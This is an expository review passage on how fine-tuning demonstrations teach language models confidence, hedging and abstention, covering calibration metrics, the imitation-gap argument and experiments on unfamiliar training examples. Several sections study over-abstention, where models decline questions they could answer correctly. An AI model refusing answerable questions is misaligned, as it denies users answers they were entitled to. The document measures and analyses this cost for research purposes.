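# How demonstration data teach language models confidence, hedging and "I don't know"

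## Demonstrations, calibration, hedging and abstention

To turn a large language model into an assistant, developers usually begin by training it to imitate example answers written by people or other models. The examples provide facts and a format, but they also show how certain to sound and when to decline to answer. Those choices suited whoever wrote the example, and the model may have more information than the writer had or, quite often, less.

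How confident a training example should sound depends on what the model learning from it knows. Asked who directed the film *Anything Else*, the model OLMo2 13B answered flatly that it was Woody Allen. After Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained it to hedge, in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, it answered that Allen was very likely the director. Allen did direct the film, so an annotator writing a training example would naturally put down the flat answer. That answer fits a model that produces Allen's name every time someone asks. The hedge fits better if the name turns up in two attempts out of three, and a model with no information about the film should answer "I don't know". The right wording can even change for one model over time. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) points out that a fine-tuning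 dataset is static, while the correct expression of uncertainty changes with the model's knowledge.

### What the training loss rewards

A base model, trained only to predict text, does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" because it is extending the pattern. Developers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach the model to answer. They collect demonstrations, each a prompt paired with an example answer, and train the model to reproduce the answer word by word. The demonstrators may be paid annotators, volunteers or other models. Soon after ChatGPT's release, training on about 10,000 human-written examples could match the state of the art. Tülu 3, a fully open training recipe from 2024, used about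 a million examples, most of them generated by models such as GPT-4o. Preference training and reinforcement learning follow SFT.

SFT keeps the loss function of pretraining but usually counts only the tokens of the answer, leaving out those of the prompt. For a prompt *x* and an example answer with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, up to a final token *T*, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

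where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token of the example, given everything before it. Training adjusts the model to make this sum small across all the demonstrations. Suppose the next token in the example is "Woody". A model that already gives it a probability of 0.80 incurs a loss of 0.22 on that token (in natural logarithms), and a model that gives it 0.02 incurs 3.91. The target is the same for both. As Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, set out, standard SFT aims at probability 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The gradient on a token's raw score is the model's probability minus that target, so "Woody" gets an upward push of 0.20 in the model that half expected it and 0.98 in the model that did not.

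This loss does not measure whether the model has learned a fact. It depends only on the probability the model assigns to the demonstrated tokens, which training tries to raise. A low probability may mean that the demonstrator chose an unusual phrase or that the model lacks the fact, and standard SFT makes a larger update in either case. It also trains the model to produce "very likely" and "I don't know" in the same way as a director's name, as tokens to reproduce after certain kinds of prompts, whether or not they describe the model's state. Some variants of SFT scale each update by the model's current probability, which weakens imitation where the model is unsure. Xie and colleagues object that this also weakens training where the model has something to learn.

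### Three things that go by the name of confidence

A model's output distribution determines the probability it gives to an answer. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read this probability from the token for each letter. Open questions take more work because the same answer can appear as different tokens, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sample 50 responses to a question, group those that mean the same, and use the largest group's share as the model's confidence.

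Expressed confidence is the certainty that a reader takes from the wording. A hedge is a word or phrase that lowers it, such as "probably" or "I think". A stated percentage is also expressed confidence, because the model generates "90%" as it does any other text, and the figure need not match the model's underlying probability. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured both the stated percentages and the underlying probabilities on the same multiple-choice questions. For the base version of Gemma 3 27B, the probability of the token "true", given a proposed answer, differed from the actual share of correct answers by about 4 percentage points on average, while the percentages the model wrote differed by 52.

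A model can also be right or wrong about whether to answer at all, independently of its probabilities and its wording. In one of the tests by Eikema and colleagues, OLMo2 13B was asked who directed *Two of Us* and named Bruce Beresford without hedging. When the prompt also asked for expressions of uncertainty, it named John Henderson. If repeated samples scatter over names like this, the low probability on each name fairly reflects the model's ignorance, and the fault lies in the unhedged wording. The reverse also happens. A model might give the same wrong drug dose in every sample and still add "please check this, I may be wrong", because its training examples always ended that way. Its probability for that dose would be far too high, and the warning would be appropriate only by accident.

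A model can make the correct decision even when its probability is wrong. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) includes the question "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?", which is about an invented book. A model that declines to answer has decided correctly, even if it would put 95% on one name when forced to name an author.

### Calibration and faithful hedging

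Calibration is agreement between confidence, stated or computed, and the share of answers that are right. Of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. The usual summary of how far a model falls short is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share right in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

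$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b \rvert$$

Here *n* is the number of answers in bin *b*, *N* is the total number of answers, acc is the share of the bin's answers that are correct, and conf is the bin's average confidence. Twenty answers are enough to show how the formula works.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Weight | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
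| 90% | 10 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.15, all of it from overconfidence in the upper row. If the model gave 60% for all twenty answers instead, the ECE would fall to zero, but a reader still couldn't tell which eight were wrong. Yona and colleagues use a case of this kind to distinguish calibration from discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), captures some of what ECE misses. It is 0.285 for the table, 0.24 with 60% throughout, and zero if the model gives 100% to the twelve correct answers and 0% to the other eight. The ECE is zero in both of the last two cases.

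Faithful hedging compares the wording with the model's internal confidence and leaves the truth out of it. Eikema and colleagues score a response as

$$F = 1 - \text{average of } \lvert D - C \rvert$$

over the assertions it contains. *C*, the confidence, is the share of sampled responses that do not contradict the assertion. *D*, the decisiveness, is how certain the assertion sounds on a scale from 0 to 1, with values taken from research on how people understand such phrases: "possible" covers roughly 0.40 to 0.55, "very likely" 0.80 to 0.90. A flat assertion that half the samples contradict has *D* = 1 and *C* = 0.5, and scores 0.5. Put "it is possible that" in front and the score rises close to 1, even if the answer is wrong.

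So a model can hedge faithfully and still be miscalibrated. In the upper row of the table, "very likely" would faithfully express 90% confidence, yet four of the ten answers are wrong. A model can also be calibrated but unfaithful, for instance if it attaches "about 60% sure" to every answer while its samples agree completely on some questions and vary widely on others. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) makes the same distinction. Yona and colleagues argue that faithfulness is the more attainable goal, because the wording only has to track something already inside the model. That seems right, but faithfulness has a considerable drawback. If a model produces an error consistently, it will still present that error as certain, and Yona and colleagues concede that only more knowledge can remove such errors.

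### Abstention, refusal and their costs

Abstention means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, and refusal means declining on safety grounds, though many researchers use one word for both. Itai and colleagues sort the causes of declining into ambiguous queries, missing knowledge and conflict with human values, and illustrate each with a pair of near-identical prompts. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous until "2006" is added. No model can know who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, but a model can know who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. A request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock calls for refusal, but a request for one on drafting a weekly meal plan does not. Missing knowledge is the difficult cause for anyone writing demonstrations, because whether an obscure fact calls for "I don't know" varies from model to model. The *Casino Royale* question is ambiguous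 for every model, and the lock-picking request is much the same for all of them.

Papers also differ on what separates a hedge from an abstention. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) treats abstention as a spectrum that includes both expressions of uncertainty and refusals of harmful requests. The grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) list "I am not sure" as an example of abstention. A grader following them could plausibly mark "I'm not sure, but I think it was Woody Allen" as an abstention, even though it contains the right answer. Abstention rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare without knowing each paper's grading rule.

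Over-abstention is declining questions that the model could have answered correctly. Itai and colleagues report two abstention rates: one on questions that call for abstention, which should be high, and one on answerable questions, which should be low. Their answerable knowledge questions concern real people, books and places, which is a convenient but imperfect proxy for what a model can answer. A small model that declines to name the author of a real but very obscure novel would count as over-abstaining, even if it was right to decline. Measuring over-abstention properly requires finding out what the particular model can answer.

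Abstaining can discard many correct answers. If a well-calibrated model is 60% confident on each of a hundred questions, declining them all avoids forty errors but loses sixty correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and fairly typical discrimination. To reduce the error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers. If the model in the hundred-question example hedges instead, the reader keeps the sixty correct answers and gets a warning about the forty wrong ones. Many benchmarks give developers little reason to teach either habit. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it.

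### Other sources of overconfidence

Demonstrations are one of several influences on a model's confidence. According to Yona and colleagues, base models learn from authoritative internet text and rarely express doubt unprompted, so some of the unhedged tone predates any demonstration. Preference training, which rewards a model for answers that people or other models rate higher, comes after demonstrations and also affects confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with SFT only, and one with SFT followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training. The DPO version was markedly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

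One theoretical reason to expect this is that minimizing the SFT loss over many examples pulls the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data. If 60 of 100 indistinguishable prompts have the answer A, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.60. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested the idea by training Qwen3-4B on the same data separately with SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO. SFT cut the average calibration error across seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034, while the other two methods made confidence less reliable.

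This result is only limited support for demonstrations in general. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so SFT was repairing earlier damage. On the open-ended tasks, the example answers were the model's own correct outputs rather than the work of a better-informed writer. The experiment also measured probabilities, not wording. SFT pulls wording towards its frequency in the data too, but this is less welcome, because if no demonstration hedges, the model that fits the data best never hedges either.

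A released assistant has usually gone through all these stages, so we cannot tell from its overconfidence alone which stage caused it. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) finds that SFT and reinforcement learning even differ in when a model's confidence is informative; after reinforcement learning, confidence is a weak signal before the model starts to reason and a strong one once it has finished. One way to isolate the effect of demonstrations is to compare checkpoints from successive stages, as Nakkiran and colleagues did. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) traces a model's abstention to individual SFT examples and compares the effects of deleting those examples, giving them more weight or rewriting them.

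## Why copying a better-informed writer produces unfounded certainty

Demonstrations can make a model sound surer than it should, even when every example answer is true and every writer was honest about what they didn't know. The model learns to imitate the writer's unhedged tone without acquiring the knowledge that justified it.

Leo Gao made this argument in a 2021 post, *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. ("Behavior cloning" is an older name for training a system to imitate demonstrations.) *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) cites the post when it warns developers against fine-tuning a model on a better model's answers, because this may train the weaker model to guess.

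### From the writer's knowledge to the model's guess

The argument starts from the training loss, which pulls the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the demonstrations. But what a demonstrator writes depends on more than the prompt. Call the extra information *h*. It might be the director's name, or the fact that the writer has never heard of the film. The demonstrator writes with whatever confidence *h* warrants. The model never sees *h*, only the prompt and the finished answer, so the best it can do with a new question is to average over the possibilities:

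$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, h)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer and *h* is the hidden information. *P*(*h* | *x*) is the probability of *h* given the prompt, and *P*(*y* | *x*, *h*) is the probability that a demonstrator who has that information would write *y*. Drawing an answer from the average of *P*(*y* | *x*, *h*), weighted by *P*(*h* | *x*), is equivalent to guessing *h* and then writing as if one had observed it.

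Suppose a model has three candidates for the director of an obscure film, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the demonstrators always know the answer to such questions. Each demonstrator writes "It was" and a name. The ideal imitator does the same, picking each of the three names with its probability. It never writes "probably", because the demonstrators never do. If the three probabilities are accurate, its sampled answers are right 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). Always choosing the most likely name would raise that to 50%, but the answers would still contain no hedge.

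This imitator's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but a user who reads one response sees no sign of the uncertainty. So the argument is consistent with the finding that SFT leaves a model's probabilities fairly well calibrated, or even improves their calibration.

The hidden information can also be a skill. A writer who is good at mental arithmetic writes 17 × 24 = 408 without using a calculator. A model that imitates this habit will skip the calculator too, whether or not it can do the multiplication. Robotics researchers found the same problem in machines that learn from a teacher with extra information. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of methods in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself, reports their finding that imitation averages away the teacher's private information and leaves the student with a provably poor policy. This shortfall is called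 the "imitation gap".

### When the model takes its own guess as evidence

A model that copies a better-informed expert can also become too certain after it guesses. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from records of the expert, without seeing where the prize was, correctly gives each box a probability of 1/2. If the model then has to choose for itself and picks box 1 at random, it predicts a prize with certainty because the opened box held the prize in every record, even though the true chance is still 1/2.

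The model has computed *P*(prize | box 1), which is 1 in the expert's records because the expert's choice depended on where the prize was. It should have computed *P*(prize | do(box 1)), the probability of a prize when the choice doesn't depend on the prize's location. The "do" marks the choice as an intervention, which provides no evidence about what happened before it.

A language model's choices are the tokens it has already written. Once a response begins "The director was Bruce Beresford", the model continues as though an informed writer had supplied the name, and an informed writer might well go on to discuss Beresford's other films. Although the model sampled the name with probabilities that reflected its uncertainty, it writes the rest of the response as if the name were settled.

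Ortega and colleagues also simulated five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An imitator that counted its own past choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. One that treated them as interventions was mostly playing the best machine by the end of each run. Three runs of twenty rounds are only an illustration, but the mathematical result is general. When some information is hidden from the model, the bias persists however much data it has and however flexible it is. The proposed remedy, which a fixed set of demonstrations cannot provide, is an expert who shows the right next step from wherever the model's own choices have led.

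The error is smaller when the prompt contains what the demonstrator knew. Someone who summarizes or translates a supplied text relies mostly on that text, which the model also sees. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, therefore limits the argument to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge, and excludes work on a supplied text and creative writing.

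### A hundred questions

Suppose a writer knows the answers to 95 of 100 questions and writes "I don't know" for the other five. A model knows the answers to only 60 of them. If it copies the writer's 5% rate of abstention regardless of its own knowledge, it declines two of the 40 questions it can't answer and asserts an answer to the other 38. It also declines three that it could have answered.

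In the reverse case, the writer knows only 40 of the 100 answers and the model knows 60. If the model copies the writer's 60% abstention rate regardless of what it knows, it withholds 36 of the answers it knows and still asserts 16 that it doesn't.

If the writer knows a share *w* of the questions and the model independently knows a share *m*, copying the writer produces unfounded answers on *w*(1 − *m*) of the questions and needless abstentions on (1 − *w*)*m*. Independence is a strong assumption, because facts that are obscure to a writer are often obscure to a model too. At the opposite extreme, the better-informed party knows everything the other knows, and the model declines exactly the questions that the writer would decline.

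| Writer knows | Model knows | Relation between the two | Asserted without knowledge | Known but withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 60 | Independent | 38 | 3 |
| 95 | 60 | Difficulty fully shared | 35 | 0 |
| 40 | 60 | Independent | 16 | 36 |
| 40 | 60 | Difficulty fully shared | 0 | 20 |

If the model and the better-informed writer find the same questions hard, the three needless abstentions disappear, but the unfounded answers only fall from 38 to 35. The model answers 95 questions and knows the answers to 60, so its unfounded answers must outnumber the known answers it withholds by 35, regardless of how much its knowledge overlaps with the writer's.

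Adding the writer's own "I don't know" answers does not repair the mismatch. The count already included them, and the writer was perfectly honest. Even if the model could tell exactly which 40 questions it didn't know, these answers would help little. With fully shared difficulty, the writer declined five of the 40 and answered the other 35 without hedging, so the training loss would be lowest if the model abstained on only one in eight of them.

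The example simplifies by treating knowledge as all or nothing and by counting every unfounded answer the same, even though some of the 38 guesses would be right.

### Fine-tuning as a function over stored facts

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion in a 2023 talk at Berkeley. According to the news site The Decoder's account of the talk, pretraining leaves a network with something like a graph of stored facts, and fine-tuning teaches it a function that uses the graph to produce answers. If a training example gives the genre of *Star Wars* as science fiction, a model that already stores this fact learns to look it up and report it. If another example gives *Solo* as the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the graph lacks that fact, the model learns to produce an answer without a stored fact to support it.

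This argument assumes that fine-tuning leaves the stored facts mostly unchanged. Readers of Goldberg's essay, which restates Schulman's argument at length, objected that training usually updates much more of the network than the last few layers, so the model might simply learn the answer. Goldberg had already addressed this in the essay. Memorizing one question and its answer does no harm, but developers want the training to generalize to new questions, and the model would generalize from such a pair by answering without knowledge. That is plausible, but it doesn't settle how much the model learns the fact and how much it learns to answer without knowledge. Experiments on unfamiliar examples, whose answers need knowledge that the base model lacks, provide direct evidence on this.

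Another reader objected that in OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper, supervised models hallucinated less than both the base models and the models trained further with reinforcement learning. But the paper measured hallucination on tasks such as summarization, where the prompt contains everything the writer used, so the hidden-knowledge argument predicts no harm from imitation on those tasks.

### Does tone follow knowledge?

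People probably write more firmly about what they know. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, tested whether this is also true of a model that writes demonstrations. They gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 mathematics problems that it solved in one-eighth to one-half of its attempts, and counted how often it used ten words that suggest doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps". The model used these words an average of 182.5 times per response when working alone and 8.8 times when its prompt included a full worked solution.

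The responses also shrank, from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900. Doubt words therefore fell by a factor of twenty per response but only by a factor of three per thousand tokens, from 14 to just under 5. The drop also depended on the kind of help. When the prompt held only the final write-up of the solution, without the reasoning that led to it, the model still used 159.8 doubt words per response.

Kim and colleagues then trained copies of the model on 800 responses of each kind, all of them correct. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the original model scored 54.8%. The copy trained on unaided responses scored 51.0%, and the copy trained on responses written with the solution in view scored 20.2%. They conclude that the second copy had learned a style that presupposes information it did not have during the test. Length could also explain the drop, since a model trained on 2,000-token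 responses may learn to stop working too early.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines how on-policy distillation affects the confidence a model states as a number. In this method, the student model writes the responses and a teacher supplies a target for every token. The teacher is the same model with extra help in its prompt, such as a demonstration or the correct solution. Because it has the answer, it puts nearly all its probability on confidence figures close to 1, and training moves the student towards the same figures. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best estimate of the teacher's success rate from the prompt alone would be the student's own success rate. On this account, the bias arises because developers choose extra information that helps the teacher succeed, not from averaging over hidden information in itself.

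Zhang and colleagues' measurements support the argument only in part. On science questions, one form of this training raised Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence from 0.90 to 0.97. Accuracy rose more, from 31% to 49%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed from 59 percentage points to 48. Most of the overconfidence therefore predated the training. When they kept the teacher's guidance on the reasoning but replaced its confidence figure with the share of the student's own attempts that succeeded, average confidence fell to 0.38. This left the model underconfident, about 12 points below its accuracy, but it is strong evidence that a student's stated confidence depends on whose knowledge the training target reflects.

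### Stronger demonstrators and smaller students

Copying produces more unfounded answers when the demonstrator is a stronger model, as it often is now. If the writer knows the answers to 99 of the 100 questions and a small student knows 30, and what each knows is independent, the student learns to give about 69 unfounded answers instead of the 38 above. Schulman predicted in the 2023 talk that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to hallucinate more often. Goldberg added that such a student may also abstain on questions that it could have answered but its teacher could not.

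Gudibande and colleagues found early evidence that a model can learn ChatGPT's authoritative tone without its accuracy. They trained LLaMA models on a broad collection of ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4 judge the tone of the results. The share of outputs with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 99%, about the same as ChatGPT's own. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 17 to 10, while ChatGPT scored 31. The researchers attributed drops like this to a mismatch between chatty training data and the benchmark, so the score may overstate any loss of knowledge. Even the model's original score, however, was well below ChatGPT's.

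In another of their experiments, however, the same model scored 22 after training on some 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the benchmark. Imitating a better-informed source on factual questions can therefore make a model more accurate. But greater accuracy does not by itself justify a model's confidence, and a model that scores 22 still gets most of the questions wrong.

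Wan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Verification to Nip Hallucination in the Bud*, compared several base models trained on the same 70,000 examples. They tested whether each base model already had the knowledge behind those examples. About 30% of the examples required knowledge that Pythia 7B lacked. The share was much lower for Llama-2 7B and lower still for Llama-2 13B. After training, the three models hallucinated on 58%, 32% and 30% of the prompts in one test set, respectively. This order is consistent with the argument, but the correlation is weak support because Pythia had learned from far less text and would probably have made more errors after any training.

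A strong teacher may also be overconfident itself, in which case the student copies certainty that was unfounded even for the teacher. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) attributes some students' hallucinations to teachers that reinforcement learning had made overconfident. It reports the worst effects on factual questions, where extra reasoning cannot make up for a missing fact.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* recommends training a student on its own responses, with the teacher only grading them, partly because students that learn from a teacher's texts can pick up its "style and confidence" without its accuracy. But Zhang and colleagues found that a teacher that grades with extra information can pass on unfounded confidence too.

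### Schulman's division of labour

In the talk, Schulman kept a limited role for demonstrations, which can show a model how to express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake. But the people who write them don't know what the model knows, so their examples cannot show it when to do these things. He proposed teaching that through reinforcement learning, by scoring answers that the model itself produces.

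The scores have to make abstention worthwhile. Goldberg suggests a high reward for a correct answer, a fairly low one for abstaining and a heavy penalty for an error. If these are 1, 0 and −3, a model that is right with probability *p* expects to score *p* − 3(1 − *p*) by answering, which is above zero only if *p* is above 0.75. Below that, "I don't know" has the higher expected score. The threshold applies to the model's own chance of being right, whatever a demonstrator knew. The model can be rewarded for saying "I don't know" only if it already does so sometimes, so Goldberg would begin with some supervised examples.

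There are reasons to doubt both halves of this division of labour. Reinforcement learning teaches a model the right times to abstain only if the reward reflects whether its answers are true. Schulman acknowledged that OpenAI's reward model at the time only predicted which of two answers people would prefer, and that people tend to approve of what sounds convincing. The claim about demonstrations depends on their writers not knowing what the model knows. But a developer can first find out what the model knows, then write "I don't know" only where it lacks the answer. Imitation could then teach the model when to abstain as well as how, if the lesson carries over to questions outside the training set.

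## How training answers to unfamiliar questions set the model's default

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's response to a question it knows nothing about depends on the unfamiliar examples in its training set. If those examples give specific answers, the model will make up specific answers to new questions it doesn't know, but if they read "I don't know", it will abstain.

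### The blind guess

Familiar examples are easy to fit, because the base model already associates the question with its answer and SFT only has to strengthen the association. For an unfamiliar example there is little to strengthen. The model can still reduce its total loss on such examples by learning which answers are common among them. Kang and colleagues call the result an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

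$$P_{\text{unf}}(y) = \arg\min_{P(y)} \sum_{(x_i,\, s_i) \in D_{\text{unf}}} L(P(y), s_i)$$

Here *D*_unf is the set of unfamiliar examples, *x*ᵢ is a prompt, *s*ᵢ is its training signal (in SFT, the example answer) and *L* is the loss. The distribution *P*(*y*) does not depend on *x*, so the guess is the same for every unfamiliar question. The hypothesis is that the model learns this guess during training and later uses it for other unfamiliar questions.

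In SFT, the single answer distribution that minimizes total loss on the unfamiliar examples matches how often each answer appears among them. Suppose the questions are multiple choice, with half the answers B and half C. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four letters has a loss of 1.39 (ln 4) per example. Putting half on B and half on C reduces the loss to 0.69 without any knowledge of the subject. If every unfamiliar example has the answer "I don't know", the model can bring the loss to zero by giving that answer whenever a question is unfamiliar, which is much easier to learn than the facts.

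When the answers are free text, the guess can't be completely blind. In a later experiment, Kang and colleagues asked a model trained with SFT for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, a puppet series. It replied that Sam was a small, yellow, furry dog who lived with a little boy. This was false, but the model had clearly used the title. This kind of default is better described as a plausible answer in the usual format. The formula is most accurate for letters and for "I don't know", where the fallback can be the same for every question.

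In the 2024 version of the paper, Kang and colleagues relate the idea to earlier findings on neural networks without pretraining. The predictions of those networks also drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. That constant reflects the whole training set, whereas Kang and colleagues hypothesize that a language model's default depends only on the unfamiliar part of the fine-tuning data.

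### Changing only the unfamiliar answers

Kang and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama 2 7B. To measure how unfamiliar a question was, they showed the base model a few solved examples followed by the question. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, they took the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right letter. They classed a question as unfamiliar if this value exceeded 0.36, meaning the model gave the right letter a probability below about 70%. They balanced the training set so that half the questions were familiar and half unfamiliar.

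One model was trained on answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. A second was trained on answers that were spread evenly for familiar questions but split equally between B and C for unfamiliar ones. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even spread and the second's approached 50% B and 50% C, even where the right answer was A or D.

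This result also suggests that the model can distinguish familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. In the second training set as a whole, B and C each made up 37.5% of the answers, and A and D 12.5% each. A model that could not tell familiar and unfamiliar questions apart would have drifted towards those proportions on both. The trained model favoured B and C only on questions that were unfamiliar to it.

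For open questions, Kang and colleagues used TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers. They sampled 12 responses to each question from the base model and classed the question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then trained models on three versions of the data.

| Training answers to familiar questions | Training answers to unfamiliar questions | Behaviour on new questions as they become less familiar |
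|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | More and more wrong answers |
| Correct | "I don't know" | More and more abstention |
| Correct, with "I don't know" placed at random | Correct, with "I don't know" placed at random | No change in the rate of abstention |

In the first version, every demonstration was true, but the model still learned to answer questions it didn't know the answers to. The second version replaced the true answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and the model increasingly abstained on such questions.

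The third version, the control, contained as many "I don't know" answers as the second, but Kang and colleagues assigned them to questions at random. Both models learned to use the phrase, but only the second, whose abstention examples matched gaps in its knowledge, used it more often on unfamiliar questions. So neither the number of abstention examples nor a general lesson that abstaining is acceptable can explain the second model's behaviour.

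A model might be able to answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the training data label the other 40 "I don't know", the model learns to decline those and answer the rest. If the 40 labels are placed at random instead, about 24 fall on questions it can answer correctly and 16 on questions it can't. A model that reproduces those frequencies declines 40% of each group, so it withholds about 24 correct answers and gives about 24 wrong ones.

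An honest writer who knows 60 of the answers would produce the same figures if the writer's knowledge were unrelated to the model's, so the random control in effect tests such a writer. Human annotators should do somewhat better than random labels because their knowledge overlaps with the model's, but a developer who adds their "I don't know" answers unchecked is relying on that overlap. Later methods label questions according to what the model itself can answer.

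Kang and colleagues attribute the differences between models to the unfamiliar examples because nothing else varied, but this is true only of the first two versions of the trivia data. The third version, the control, also put "I don't know" on some familiar questions, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from those labels and how much from the specific answers that remained on unfamiliar questions. Comparing the first two versions is therefore a better test of the hypothesis, though the control also shows that the placement of the labels matters.

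The same pattern appeared in Mistral 7B. Both models are small by current standards, and the researchers trained each on one narrow task instead of the broad mixture used to train an assistant. They also acknowledge that the hypothesis covers only entirely unfamiliar questions. Many real questions are partly familiar, and the cut-offs put some of these in the unfamiliar group. For example, a trivia question that the base model answered correctly five times out of 12 was still assigned "I don't know".

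### The same default under rewards

Kang and colleagues repeated the tests with reinforcement learning. Here *P*_unf is the behaviour that earns the highest average reward over the unfamiliar examples. On MMLU they added a fifth option, E, for abstaining. A right answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3. Abstaining earned −3 under one reward scheme and 0 under the other.

A blind guess among four letters is right a quarter of the time, so it earns

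$$0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times (-3) = -1.75$$

on average. That is better than −3 and worse than 0. As questions became less familiar, the model under the first scheme guessed more and more at random, and the model under the second abstained more and more. The results on TriviaQA were similar.

For a question that the model would answer correctly with probability *p*, the expected reward for answering is 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 3. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if *p* is above 0.6 when abstaining earns 0, but for any *p* above zero when abstaining earns −3. An ideal learner would apply the 60% threshold to each question separately. The blind guess is cruder because it is a single policy for the whole group. If the model treats a question as unfamiliar, it says "I don't know" even when it would be right 65% of the time.

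Before these runs, Kang and colleagues used SFT to teach the models to abstain on about half of the MMLU questions and 40% of the trivia questions, so the models already abstained sometimes and the rewards could strengthen that behavior. Goldberg recommended this kind of supervised start.

Reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, also learn a default from their unfamiliar training examples. Kang and colleagues trained some to judge whether an answer was correct. Models whose unfamiliar training examples were all correct answers gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general, including false ones, while models whose unfamiliar examples were all incorrect gave low scores.

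Reinforcement learning doesn't avoid the mismatch between a better-informed writer and the model if the reward model learned from texts it lacked the knowledge to judge. For biographies and plot summaries, Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's answers, with labels from an automatic fact-checker. It greatly overrated responses on unfamiliar subjects. They trained another on answers from Llama 2 7B, the model it was built on. Since Llama's answers on subjects it didn't know were mostly wrong, this reward model learned to score unfamiliar claims low. In the 2024 version of their paper, Kang and colleagues report that 47% of the facts in biographies were true after supervised fine-tuning alone, 53% after reinforcement learning with the first reward model and 64% with the second. For plot summaries, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%.

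### Finding and rewriting the examples that matter

Kang and colleagues used purpose-built datasets, but an ordinary SFT mixture contains tens of thousands of varied examples that nobody has sorted by familiarity. *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, by Luo, Wang and colleagues, searches such a mixture for the examples that most affect abstention and then changes them. The researchers trained four base models of 1 to 7 billion parameters (two sizes of OLMo2, Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma3-4B) on 64,000 examples from the Tülu 3 mixture.

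The search used influence functions, which estimate how a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more in the loss. For an example *z*, the estimate is

$$I_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters, *L* is the SFT loss on the example, and *H* describes the curvature of the training loss. The quantity *f* is the behaviour of interest, here the average log-probability that the model gives to abstaining answers on 300 separate questions. The formula compares the direction in which the example moves the parameters with the direction that makes abstention more likely. A positive score predicts that more weight on the example would increase abstention, and a negative score predicts a decrease.

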